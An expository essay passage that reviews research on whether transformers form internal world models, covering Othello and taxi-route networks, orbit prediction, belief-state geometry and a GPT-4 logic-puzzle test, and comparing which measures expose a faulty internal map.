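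Training data had a similar effect on Othello networks. A network trained on random games did well on the same-state test and produced nearly perfect games even when some moves were forced. A network trained on human championship games failed both tests, although the two had looked similar on earlier measures. Championship players and sensible drivers rarely get into strange situations, so a network trained only on their behavior has few examples from which to learn what is legal there.

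### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside the taxi networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They found a distinct pattern of activity for almost every intersection. Using these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested.

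The researchers tested whether the network used these patterns by editing its activations to change the taxi's represented position. In each of 200 trials, the taxi was one move from its destination. The researchers subtracted the pattern for its actual intersection and added the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The network then chose the correct move from the new position in 93 per cent of trials. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it in only 8 per cent of trials when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections instead.

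The network also stored how the streets connect. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the activity pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a move, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets. Another part of the activity represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

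If the map is good, overlap between the network's intersection patterns could explain the strange routes. The patterns overlap because the network fits more than 4,500 of them into a space with far fewer dimensions. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection gets weaker, and overlapping patterns can obscure it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at some other intersection. These errors are often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

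This explanation also changes what the same-state test appears to measure. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both histories identified the same, correct intersection. When the researchers kept the histories but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The failures came from errors in tracking position later in the ride, not from a failure to represent the two histories as ending at the same intersection.

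As a further check, they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The proportion of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success with detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent, and the same-state score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Many failures remained, so the account of how the network loses its place may be incomplete, but the evidence that it has a map and uses it is much stronger.

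The networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in one network and 17 per cent in the other. Vafa and colleagues' probe had been right over 90 per cent of the time for both, but it was scored on individual steps of routes. If most routes use the same busy streets, a probe can score well on steps while reliably identifying few intersections.

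### Orbits without Newton's forces

The orbit experiment mentioned earlier comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The network predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, leaving less than a ten-thousandth of the variation unexplained. But when the researchers trained it further to produce forces, those forces implied nonsensical laws of gravity.

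Vafa and colleagues looked for the implied laws with a program that searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers about forces. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include r. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. A simpler program that received the true masses and positions led to the right law every time.

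They turned the idea of retraining a network on related tasks into a general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in missing data in one way rather than another. They create many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the world, train copies of the network on a few examples of each, and see how the copies answer the rest. For Othello, they randomly assigned each board position an answer of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, and one that had learned nothing before the new tasks scored 0.71.

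When the researchers retrained an Othello network to output the board, it often got the board wrong but produced one with the same legal moves as the true board. It seemed to have kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, whose internal patterns are most alike for intersections with the same legal turns, but that network also had an accurate map. Poor performance after retraining is therefore good evidence that a network doesn't *readily use* a model for new tasks, but weaker evidence that it has none. Vafa and colleagues say they are testing how a network learns, not what its activations encode.

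### Kepler's network and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggested why the orbit network had failed. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, whose internal codes started out random, so nothing in its design indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these codes with an R² of only 0.86. A network with such a blurred map of space would struggle to calculate the distance that Newton's law requires. (The map might have been stored in a form that a linear probe can't read, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge and as the Othello network's colours were.)

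They trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks more robust. They also varied how many earlier positions each network could see. Newton's laws need only two. The next position is roughly

next = current + (current − previous) + acceleration × (time step)²

A planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where gravity accelerates it towards the sun by 1. It is now at (1, 0), and one time step of 0.2 earlier it was at (0.980, −0.199). If it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity reduces the first coordinate by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

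A network that sees a hundred earlier positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and continue along the curve without calculating any force. The network appears to have done this. With two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the figures were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

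The network with the longer context also predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Someone choosing between the networks by their accuracy on orbits would therefore pick the one with the less precise record of the force. That network is still a sound model of orbits, since the planets in these simulations do move in ellipses, but it is a poor model for other purposes, such as predicting the path of a planet that a rocket is pushing. Liu and colleagues read the activations but didn't edit them, so they haven't yet shown that either network uses the quantities their probes found.

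### Beliefs about a hidden process

In the Othello and taxi experiments, the history determines the state exactly. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies processes whose state an observer may have to guess. The simplest example prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point tries to predict the next digit.

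The process is equally likely to start with the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. Suppose the observer reads "01". The first digit can't have been the fixed 1, because it was a 0. It can't have been the random digit either, because the fixed 0 would have come next. It must have been the fixed 0, so the second digit was the fixed 1, and the observer is certain that a random digit comes next.

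Suppose the observer reads "10" instead. The 1 may have been the fixed 1, followed by a random digit that happened to be 0, or it may have been a random digit, followed by the fixed 0. These two cases are equally likely, so the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

| Digits read | Chance that the fixed 0 is next | Chance that the fixed 1 is next | Chance that the random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after it is 1 |
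|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ¾ |

The observer gives the next digit the same odds in both cases, but has different beliefs about the process and so different expectations for the digit after that. A network trained only to predict the next digit might merge the two cases or keep them distinct.

Shai and colleagues treated each belief as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities, and tested whether a network's activations contained the same arrangement of points. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal observer's beliefs form a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear map from the network's 64 activations reproduced this pattern closely, even when the researchers fitted the map to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern disappeared,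 so the fitting procedure hadn't created it.

In another process, many different beliefs imply the same odds for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-digit odds (R² = 0.31). So the network represented beliefs differently even when they implied the same odds for the next digit. The researchers found the full pattern only by combining the activations of all the network's layers.

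A network that must carry everything it remembers in a single internal state needs these distinctions to make the best possible predictions later on. That argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to a transformer, which can look back at the earlier digits, and this makes the result more informative. However, prediction doesn't force the beliefs to take this form. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. It would make the same predictions as an ideally trained network, but with different internal representations.

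Shai and colleagues found that the networks' activations mirror an ideal observer's beliefs. Their experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and at most three symbols. They didn't test whether the networks update their beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule, or whether editing the activation patterns would change the predictions. The Othello research had similar evidence before anyone edited the activations.

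### Large language models

Testing a large language model in this way is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the states of the world behind ordinary text. Vafa and colleagues (2024) therefore used small logic puzzles with clues about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on the same-state test. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the score is weak evidence about current systems. The cause of the low score is also uncertain, because the taxi research indicates that a model can score low on this test by losing track partway through.

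More recent work also suggests that a model can have information without using it. According to Beckmann and colleagues, Lepori and co-authors found in 2026 that language models can form representations from the text they are given and then fail to use them when needed. If so, a language model's wrong answer is not good evidence that the relevant information is missing from its activations.

### Which measures caught a faulty model

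The two taxi networks below show how much the choice of measure matters. The last row is from Beckmann and colleagues, and the other rows are from Vafa and colleagues.

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, one turn in ten replaced at random | 8% | 100% |
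| Same-state score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of true differences between states that the network respects | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Intersections that researchers can reliably identify from its activations | 12.7% | 99.6% |

The measures in the first two rows test prediction in familiar conditions, and they don't detect the bad map at all. Detours reveal it, as do both tests that compare longer continuations. All of these measure behaviour, so a defender of premise 3 can fairly say that behaviour revealed the fault once the researchers examined enough of it. Behaviour was less reliable for diagnosing the random-walk network. Its same-state score and impossible streets correctly indicated a problem, but they led careful researchers to attribute it to the map when the network was losing track of its position.

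Average code length would have been no better at revealing these faults. The random-walk network most often gets lost late in a ride that is still far from its destination, but only about one step in a thousand is of this kind in rides like those it was trained on. If the network needed two extra bits at each of those steps, its average code length would rise by only 0.002 bits per turn. Such steps are about 54 times as common in the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map, where the same weakness would add about 0.11 bits per turn. A compression score can therefore reveal the fault, but only if someone has thought to include rides like these in the data.
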